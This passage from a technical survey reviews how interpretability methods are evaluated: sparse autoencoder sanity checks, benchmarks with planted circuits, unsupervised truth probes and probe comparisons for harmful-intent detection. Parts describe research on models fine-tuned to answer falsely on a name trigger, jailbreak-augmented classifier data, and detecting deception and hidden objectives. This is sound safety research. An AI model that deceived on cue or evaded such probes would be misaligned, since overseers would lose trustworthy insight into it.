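$$Wx = \sum_j a_j (W g_j)$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths $a_j$ are the same and the sum is just as sparse. An SAE can therefore find latents that follow individual words even though the network has learned nothing about them. Heap and colleagues showed in small simulations that random networks may preserve this structure or even sharpen it. They did not determine which effect explains their main result.

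The result undermines only the inference that an SAE with a high average label score has found something the model learned. The label on a single-word latent can still be quite accurate, and the SAE may describe the random network correctly.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the opposite control, keeping the trained language model and randomising parts of the SAE. In the *frozen decoder* baseline, the latents' directions are random and fixed, while the encoder learns when to use them. In the *frozen encoder* baseline, the weights that determine what activates each latent are random and fixed, while the thresholds and directions are learned. In the *soft-frozen decoder* baseline, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point,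 so it can rotate by up to about 37 degrees.

They tested these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Besides explained variance and label scores, they used two tests that are not strictly internal metrics, because they need human-labelled data. *Sparse probing* checks how well a single latent picks out a concept such as a text's language or sentiment. *Causal editing* transfers latent strengths from one word to another and checks that only the intended fact changes. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the intended change works and how well everything else is preserved.

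The table gives results averaged over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of top-k SAEs that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. The results are from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token. The label scores below the table come from a single run.

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
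| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' table comes close to trained SAEs on every measure, although their summary says the baselines match them. The summary's probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and its editing figure of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across all the models and layers, trained SAEs had significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Some of the gaps are small, though. Guessing gives 0.50 in the probing test, so the frozen decoder, whose directions are random and fixed, achieved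 most of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any concept at right angles to that start. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the latents had plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.69, while probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

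On the other layer of Gemma and on Llama, the editing scores are weak evidence about either kind of SAE. An edit that does nothing gets about half the maximum score, because it leaves every other fact unchanged. On Llama, one broken baseline that reconstructed nothing scored 0.485, and the fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527. With such a small gap, one would expect random baselines to score close to the trained SAE.

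### SAEBench and whether its scores agree

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to replace the habit of ranking SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity alone. It runs eight evaluations. Six cover reconstruction, label scores, sparse probing, the causal editing test, feature absorption, and how well the SAE can remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. The other two test whether the SAE separates concepts. In *spurious correlation removal*, researchers train a classifier on data where profession and gender coincide, switch off the latents tied to gender, and see whether the classifier gets better at predicting profession. In *targeted probe perturbation*, they switch off the latents for one category and check whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

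They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, most of them on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. When fewer than 100 latents were active, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, came fifth. But within the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight evaluations, including absorption and sparse probing. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and label scores for every type, but it also made absorption worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SAE B in the example above has the same pattern.

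Karvonen and colleagues declined to merge the eight results into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary and users want different things. This leaves open how to choose an SAE when the results disagree. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, compared how the scores ranked the same SAEs, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs, but only 0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting. Researchers trying to improve a method mostly make the second kind of comparison.

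Some of this disagreement is noise. On several measures, a different one of the four Matryoshka variants scored best in each of three training runs. The two separation tests have more serious faults. With 500 latents switched off, SAEs scored worse on both the longer they trained. On artificial data, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Chanin advises researchers to avoid both tests, which are two of the five evaluations that Matryoshka SAEs won.

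### What the scores are good for

Of the measures in Chanin's audit, reconstruction error separated SAEs most clearly and consistently. It is also easy to compute and needs no labelled concepts, whereas the supervised tests examine only a small fraction of a dictionary's latents. It is therefore useful for noticing that a training run has gone wrong, or for choosing between two settings of the same recipe. Korznikov and colleagues' results support this use, since explained variance separated the trained SAEs from the baselines in every comparison.

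But Heap and colleagues' results limit what reconstruction can show. It can reveal that an SAE is bad, but it gives little evidence of whether the underlying network learned anything. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. Failing a reconstruction threshold can therefore be strong evidence against an SAE, even though passing is only weak evidence for it. For example, if 98% of useful SAEs and 80% of useless ones reach some level of reconstruction, failing to reach it lowers the probability that an SAE is useful from 50% to 9%.

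Label scores are also informative. They fell to about chance in Heap and colleagues' control, where tokens had no consistent representation, so a language model cannot write a convincing label for just any latent. Accurate labels may work well for browsing a model's activations and forming guesses, even if many describe single words. But the average label score does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

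Heap and colleagues found that SAEs learned more complex and abstract latents from trained models than from random networks, but they criticize the averages for often missing this difference. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their paper as a criticism of current evaluation and not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In their other experiment, on artificial data, most of the SAE types they tested missed the great majority of the planted concepts despite good reconstruction.

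They propose that anyone who introduces a new type of SAE should train the three frozen baselines alongside it, run the same tests on all of them and repeat the training where possible. They also recommend reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. This would show readers how much of a score a partly random SAE can reach. They do not say how large a gap should count as success, so a supporter and a sceptic could agree that a trained SAE scores 0.72 and a random one 0.69 but disagree about what the trained SAE learned.

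## Models and data built with known answers

People can disagree about whether a score of 0.72 is meaningfully better than 0.69 because they have no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses. Researchers can create ground truth by planting known answers, but only in artificial data or specially trained models.

### Artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $g_i$, each of length one, in a space of 100 dimensions. They treated these as the true concepts and built each artificial activation by adding a few of them together:

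$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, g_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 when concept $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, a random number usually close to 1. Activations contain 20 concepts on average. In one version of the data, all concepts are equally common. In the other, the rarest appear in about three of every million activations and the most common in 6%, which imitates the long tail of rare latents in SAEs trained on real models.

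They then trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Researchers have to guess both numbers for a real model, so these SAEs had an advantage. To score the result, Korznikov and colleagues compared each planted direction with the direction $d_j$ of every latent and kept the best cosine similarity:

$$\text{recovery}(g_i) = \max_j \frac{g_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

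A planted concept counted as found if this exceeded 0.8. A dictionary of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 concepts. BatchTopK recovered 3, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each individual activation, which makes training less likely to settle on a different decomposition. In the long-tailed version, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

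How bad this is depends on what the user wants. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent concepts. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of concepts account for about 55% of occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. So the TopK SAE could have missed more than half the concepts and still covered nearly all occurrences. That may satisfy someone who wants a summary of typical activations, but alignment researchers often look for something rare, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested, so the missing concepts matter more to them.

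The artificial data may also be harder for SAEs than real activations, because twenty concepts present at once in 100 dimensions is crowded. The overlaps between random directions add up, and by a rough calculation dozens of absent concepts line up with a typical activation as well as a present one does. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and SAEs trained on it usually have 20 to 200 active latents, which suggests less crowding if the number of active latents is a guide to the number of concepts. But crowding cannot fully explain why the three SAEs failed on equally common concepts, since the TopK SAE learned nearly all the directions from the same data.

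Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that most synthetic tests are too small and unrealistic to be informative. Their standard dataset has 16,384 concepts, some of which depend on others (as "spaniel" implies "dog") or tend to occur together. They match latents to concepts one to one, so a single latent cannot count as a match for several concepts. They also check whether each latent is active on the same activations as its concept, because a latent can point in the right direction but be active on the wrong activations.

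Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this method to find a new fault in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which have a more elaborate encoder. These SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the planted concepts. On a real model, where the concepts aren't known in advance, the better reconstruction would have looked like progress.

In both datasets, every activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, which is the hypothesis behind SAEs. The tests can therefore show whether an SAE would find the concepts if the hypothesis were true, but they provide no evidence that a language model's activations have this form.

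### Transformers with planted algorithms

Other researchers plant a whole algorithm. Their target is usually a *circuit*, the components and connections in a network that carry out a particular task. Tracr translates short programs directly into transformer weights, so the circuit is known exactly. But most of these weights are zero and the transformer has no superposition, so a method tuned on it may be useless on a trained network.

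In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the known circuit while making the weights more natural. They trained new transformers to imitate the algorithms. During training, they ran a transformer on one input but replaced one component's value with the value it would have on another input. They made the corresponding swap in the algorithm and penalised the transformer when the two outputs differed. This trains components to play the parts assigned to them.

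An earlier version of the technique swapped only the components that had been assigned a part, so a network could pass every check while its unassigned components computed some of the answer. Gupta and colleagues also swap the unassigned components and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until they passed both kinds of check on every validation example. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 implement Tracr programs. The last implements a simplified circuit for *indirect object identification*, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

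Known circuits let Gupta and colleagues rank methods that earlier comparisons had failed to separate. ACDC tests the network's connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing learns which components it can remove. The two had scored about equally on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on the 16 planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC did not differ significantly from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which needs less computation and estimates the effect of each connection from the network's gradients.

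Part of that ranking may come from the planting. Subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching both depend on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models. They suspect that training to 100% on both conditions caused this. If so, a method could score badly for a reason that would not apply to an ordinary model.

InterpBench does not yet evaluate SAEs. Gupta and colleagues left them out because a small model that performs one task has too few concepts to need superposition.

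### Facts about cities and a common benchmark

*RAVEL* (2024), by Jing Huang and colleagues, is the source of the causal editing test that SAE researchers use. It tests methods on an unmodified model, using facts that the model already states correctly, such as a city's country, continent and language. On Llama 2 7B, the best method tested was a version of *distributed alignment search* (DAS) trained on several attributes at once. DAS uses labelled examples to learn directions along which swapping the activation changes the model's answers in the expected way.

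*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), brought these approaches together. It compares methods on the same models and inputs, using four main tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Part of the test data is private, so nobody can tune a method on it.

The circuit localisation track asks which connections a model needs for a task. Mueller and colleagues keep a proposed circuit $C$, replace everything outside it with values from a different input, and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives:

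$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, $N$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced. If $f = 1$, the circuit behaves like the full model. The final score is the area between $f$ and 1 across circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.7. The best average score came from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, in the version that averages gradients between two inputs, and several related methods came close.

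In the causal-variable localisation track, researchers try to find where the model stores a particular quantity. They write down an algorithm the model might use, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. They run the model on 17 + 25, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps for which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

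Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs that other teams had released for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. To make the comparison fair, they used the same supervised procedure to choose relevant units from the model's neurons, from SAE latents or from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. DAS learned its own directions from the labels. These are some results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers:

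| | Position of the right answer (easy science questions) | A city's continent | A city's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 75 | 62 |
| Neurons | 63 | 66 | 54 |
| Principal components | 64 | 63 | 50 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 64 | 53 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 48 | 45 |

SAE latents were no better than neurons, and clearly worse on the multiple-choice tasks. This is a serious result for anyone who expected an SAE to provide better units than the raw activation. It matters less to people who valued SAEs for discovery, because the researchers already had labels for the variable they wanted.

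On addition, every method scored about as well as chance with Gemma, and there were only faint signs of success with Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry variable, or may store it in a form that no linear method can isolate. They could not tell which, because they had guessed the models' algorithm rather than built it in. The track has known answers for what the outputs should be after a swap, but not for what happens inside the model.

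Other teams have since improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped on the circuit track and that non-linear transformations helped substantially on the causal-variable track. The second improvement is harder to interpret because a sufficiently flexible transformation might build the variable from other information in the activation. A higher score would then not necessarily mean that the method had found something the model uses.

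### Unsupervised truth probes

Researchers who wanted to read off what a model knows faced a similar problem. A model may output something false because it has learned to repeat human mistakes, even though its activations contain the right answer. A linear probe could detect that answer if researchers had labelled examples, but they can't label questions that nobody can answer yet.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a probing method that needs no labels. The researchers write out a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect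 which word comes last.

The probe turns the two activations into probabilities, $p^+$ that the "Yes" version is true and $p^-$ that the "No" version is true. Training makes the following loss small, averaged over all questions:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \left[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Without the second term, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. The probe's final answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features in a language model are likely to.

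"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" evaluated contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets with known answers, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS sorts answers into two groups, but its loss does not determine which group is "true", so the paper used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. A useless probe would therefore score at least 50%.

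One further test came closer to their goal. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the model. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

These results fit the claim that CCS finds a model's knowledge. They would also be likely if CCS found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, and in these datasets that feature was the right answer.

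*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If $h$ is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it does not, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes the first term of the loss $[h - h]^2 = 0$. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, shows that for any trained probe, replacing both probabilities by one minus their value on any chosen set of questions reverses the answers to those questions and leaves the loss unchanged.

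The theorems prove only that such probes exist. They might not be linear, or training might never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, added distracting features to the data and looked at what the probes learned. In the most artificial experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

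They got a similar result when the prompt contained the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, on each review. The probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the rest gave the right ones. The other unsupervised methods resisted this distraction. Accuracy also changed noticeably with the wording of natural prompts that had no planted distraction. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS agreed closely with a method based on principal components that ignores consistency, so the special loss in CCS probably contributed little.

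This is about as close as alignment research comes to the counterexamples that broke defences against adversarial images. Burns and colleagues had made a specific claim about their loss, so a proof could refute the reasoning behind it. Farquhar and colleagues go further and conjecture that future unsupervised methods will also fail to distinguish a model's own knowledge from the beliefs it attributes to a character. They also admit that the Alice result has a less interesting explanation, in which the probe detects only whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match.

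### Models that lie on cue

In the same month, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, published a test in which the difference between a model's knowledge and its output was known. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

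The hardest test trains a probe only on Alice's easiest questions and applies it to Bob's hardest ones. This imitates cases where people can check easy answers but must rely on the probe when the model gets hard ones wrong. Mallen and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Probes that had learned Bob's answers set the floor, which averaged 0.53, and probes that had learned the right answers in Alice's prompts set the ceiling, which averaged 0.87. The table shows how much of that gap each probe recovered.

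| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |
| Principal components | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Principal components | All | 36% |

All five used pairs of opposite answers, as CCS does. The CCS probe worked moderately well when the researchers trained it only on prompts where the model was truthful. But a method without labels is useful because people can train it on everything, including questions where they cannot trust the model. When trained that way, the probe recovered 15%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, not far above guessing. Bob's answers were probably one more prominent feature for the probe to find.

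The labelled probe did better, which weakens the original case for going without labels. On these models, labels for easy questions were enough to recover most of the truth about hard ones. We still don't know how well that would work for questions beyond human ability, since people could check the answers to the "hard" questions here.

Attempts to repair CCS continued after the refutation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge and proposes normalising the activations differently. This might remove a distraction like "Banana", but it is less obvious how it could separate the model's beliefs from Alice's. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still listed extracting latent knowledge among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, so the goal outlived the criticism. Their list is weak evidence about how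 many groups were still pursuing that goal without labels in 2025 and 2026, but refuting one loss does not rule out the whole line of work.

### Whether planted results carry over

A method that recovers planted answers is useful to alignment researchers only if it also works on structure that ordinary training produced. Mallen and colleagues added the mistakes to their quirky models with a small change to the weights, after the models had already learned from ordinary text. The right answers were still almost as easy to read from the activations in Bob's prompts (AUROC 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867). They might be harder to read in a model that had learned to deceive over a long training run.

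Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their planted circuits were. The weights they examined were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than like Tracr's. They also ran ACDC on planted and ordinarily trained models, disabled the components it rejected, and found that both kinds lost accuracy in a similar pattern. However, the output sometimes changed when they set components outside the planted circuit to zero. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, although many researchers consider this test unreliable.

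Even when a model with a planted circuit has weights similar to those of ordinary models, the same methods may not perform best on both. Mueller and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They trained a model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification and ran the same methods on ordinary models that do the task. For the planted circuit, the score measures how well a method separates true connections from false ones, and higher is better. For the ordinary models, it measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, and lower is better.

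| | Planted circuit | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each connection separately, did worse than random on the planted circuit but had the best score on GPT-2 Small. Information flow routes, which keeps a connection when the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, tied with attribution patching on the planted circuit but did worse than a random circuit on Gemma.

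Gupta and colleagues hoped that their benchmark would work as a worst case, so that a method that failed on it would also fail on large models. The GPT-2 result is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, because there was only one planted model, the two scores measure different things, and Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching on fewer examples because it is slow. The information flow result is at least as worrying, because it suggests that a good score on a planted circuit can also fail to carry over.

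The best evidence that SAE findings on artificial data transfer to language models is that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data reproduces faults researchers had already seen on language models. These include good reconstruction with poor latents, weak probing results, and a trade-off in which latents that are active more often catch more of a concept's occurrences but also raise more false alarms. This makes the data more credible for diagnosing known problems. It is weaker support for ranking new SAE types, because the same fault can have different causes in artificial data and in a language model.

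A natural next step is to test methods on larger and less controlled models. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, argue that the controlled settings of InterpBench, RAVEL and MIB limit what these benchmarks can reveal about frontier models. In auditing experiments, one team plants a hidden objective in a full-sized language model and others try to find it. These experiments partly address the concern about size, but they still rely on a planted objective.

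## Detection tasks: sparse autoencoders against simple probes

People can label ordinary prompts for detection tasks, so nobody has to plant anything. In early 2025, two groups used such tasks to compare SAEs with simple probes, and the probes did better both times.

### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues published their comparison in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. In an earlier progress update, their interpretability team at Google DeepMind had named scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

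The team wanted a task that they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and that might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent *out of distribution*, on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. On familiar prompts, a linear probe ought to win because it can use everything in the activation. But this also means it can rely on coincidental patterns in the training prompts. The argument for SAEs was that a probe restricted to a few latents, each representing something like danger or violence, should pick up fewer of these patterns and so could do better on unfamiliar prompts.

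The team drew its training data from two public datasets, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca. To make some examples harder to classify, they attached jailbreaks to harmful requests and turned alarming texts into harmless requests, for example by telling the model to ignore the text. The test set used two jailbreaks that the probes had not seen, two new harmless instructions (repeat the text in capitals, list synonyms) and prompts from other sources. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

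The linear probe scored every harmful prompt above every harmless one in the training and validation sets (an AUROC of 1.0), and its AUROC on the new prompts was about 0.999. Probes on a single latent were much worse and failed to fit even the training set. Probes on several latents could fit it. The team says in its summary that about 20 latents are needed, but in the detailed results most of the gap closes from five latents upwards. These probes generalised to the new prompts less well than the linear probe did, contrary to the team's prediction.

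The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe partly because they had learned from ordinary text and had never seen the chat model's own replies. Training new SAEs on chats and fine-tuning the old ones helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from information the SAE loses. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. With a fine-tuned SAE, performance on the new prompts still fell by 0.039.

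Since the linear probe was almost perfect, no SAE probe could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. Smith and colleagues would still have counted it as a good sign if SAEs had come close to the linear probe while working in a non-trivially different way.

### 113 datasets and a pool of baselines

Results from one concept and one model could be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used the base version of Gemma 2 9B, and the core ones were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B with a different type of SAE.

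To build an SAE probe, they recorded each latent's strength $f_i$ on the last token of every training prompt and computed how much its average differed between the two classes:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(x_j) \,\right|$$

$T_1$ is the set of training prompts with the answer "yes" and $T_0$ is the set with the answer "no". The sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, fitted only to the 16 or 128 latents with the largest $\Delta_i$. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the raw activations.

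Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether adding SAE probes to the five baselines would improve results, which they call the "quiver of arrows" test. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. Adding an option can lower the test score. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test. Something similar happened with plentiful, balanced data, where they chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks and average test performance fell slightly.

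That was the easy case, in which nobody expected SAEs to shine. The paper's real interest was in four harder regimes:

- data scarcity, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples;
- class imbalance, where "yes" examples make up between 5% and 95% of the data;
- label noise, where the researchers flip up to half of the training labels;
- covariate shift, where the test prompts differ from the training prompts, for instance because they are in another language.

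When training data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the selection procedure sometimes chose them on as many as 40 datasets. With noisy labels or shifted prompts, validation data would have been a misleading basis for choosing a probe, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did not outperform logistic regression in either case, and it often generalised worse on the eight datasets with covariate shift.

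One of the eight cases shows why. The task was to say whether an English text contains the phrase "living room", and a single latent did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64. The latent responded to the English words and did not activate at all on the French translation. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have led a reader to expect it to work in French too.

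### Early wins that disappeared

Some months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels published a post with results much more favorable to SAE probes. Across about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 examples. The probes did better still with corrupted labels. Kantamneni and Engels recommended adding SAE probes to the practitioner's toolkit, but they had withdrawn the recommendation by February 2025.

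*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until somebody built a stronger baseline, though the researchers had wanted SAEs to win. On the noisy datasets, the early wins came from comparing the best test scores, which a practitioner does not know when choosing a probe. When the researchers had to choose by validation score, they could not reliably tell when the SAE probe was the better option, and concluded that they had probably been right by chance.

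The case of longer texts is more instructive, since another team had published a positive result. Researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse when the probe used each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random subset of their datasets. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

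$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\, (x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ sets the weight $a_t$ of each token, and the learned vector $v$ acts as an ordinary linear probe. With this baseline in the pool, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The researchers also found that SAEs could expose faults in datasets. CoLA is a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and the sentences where it disagreed with the labels often looked ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a classifier using this one latent did better than logistic regression, presumably because a classifier limited to a single fixed latent is less able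 to fit labelling mistakes. In another dataset, a latent for full stops separated text by ChatGPT from text by people because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop.

However, logistic regression could find both problems too. When the researchers ran the probe over a large body of text, it was most active on punctuation. The SAE was still more convenient because labels for its latents already existed on Neuronpedia, a public website, but nobody measured how much time this saved. The researchers also suspect that their substitute would fail when the feature that reveals the problem is only the second or third most relevant.

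### How the DeepMind team reasoned from the losses

Smith and colleagues also found faults in their own data. An early SAE probe relied on a latent for question marks, and they found that only the harmless Alpaca prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The clean-up also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the final scores understate what SAEs contributed. The team thinks it could probably have found the faults without SAEs, given more time.

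Smith and colleagues also discuss work by Karvonen and others, in which switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce. They mention promising signs in removing concepts from image generators, auditing models, and suggesting hypotheses about labelled text. But they consider most of the successes with clear baselines niche or contrived. "Is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily.

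The team did not treat any single failure as strong evidence, because nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs. They gave more weight to how hard it was to find clear wins. Besides the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, they cited a finding by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

The argument works best against the strongest hopes for SAEs. Suppose a transformative method would beat the baselines on half of all reasonable tasks, and an occasionally useful one on a tenth. The probability of ten losses in a row would be about 0.1% for the transformative method and 35% for the occasionally useful one. Such a record is strong evidence against the view that SAEs are transformative, but it is quite compatible with SAEs sometimes helping. The team reached roughly this conclusion, calling SAEs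 unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and keeping them as one tool among others.

The calculation assumes that the losses were independent, but they were not. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, and both studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. A fault in those SAEs would have produced both results. The replication on Llama makes this explanation less likely. So does a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues of eight types of SAE on a smaller Gemma model, which found no statistically significant improvement from older types to newer ones.

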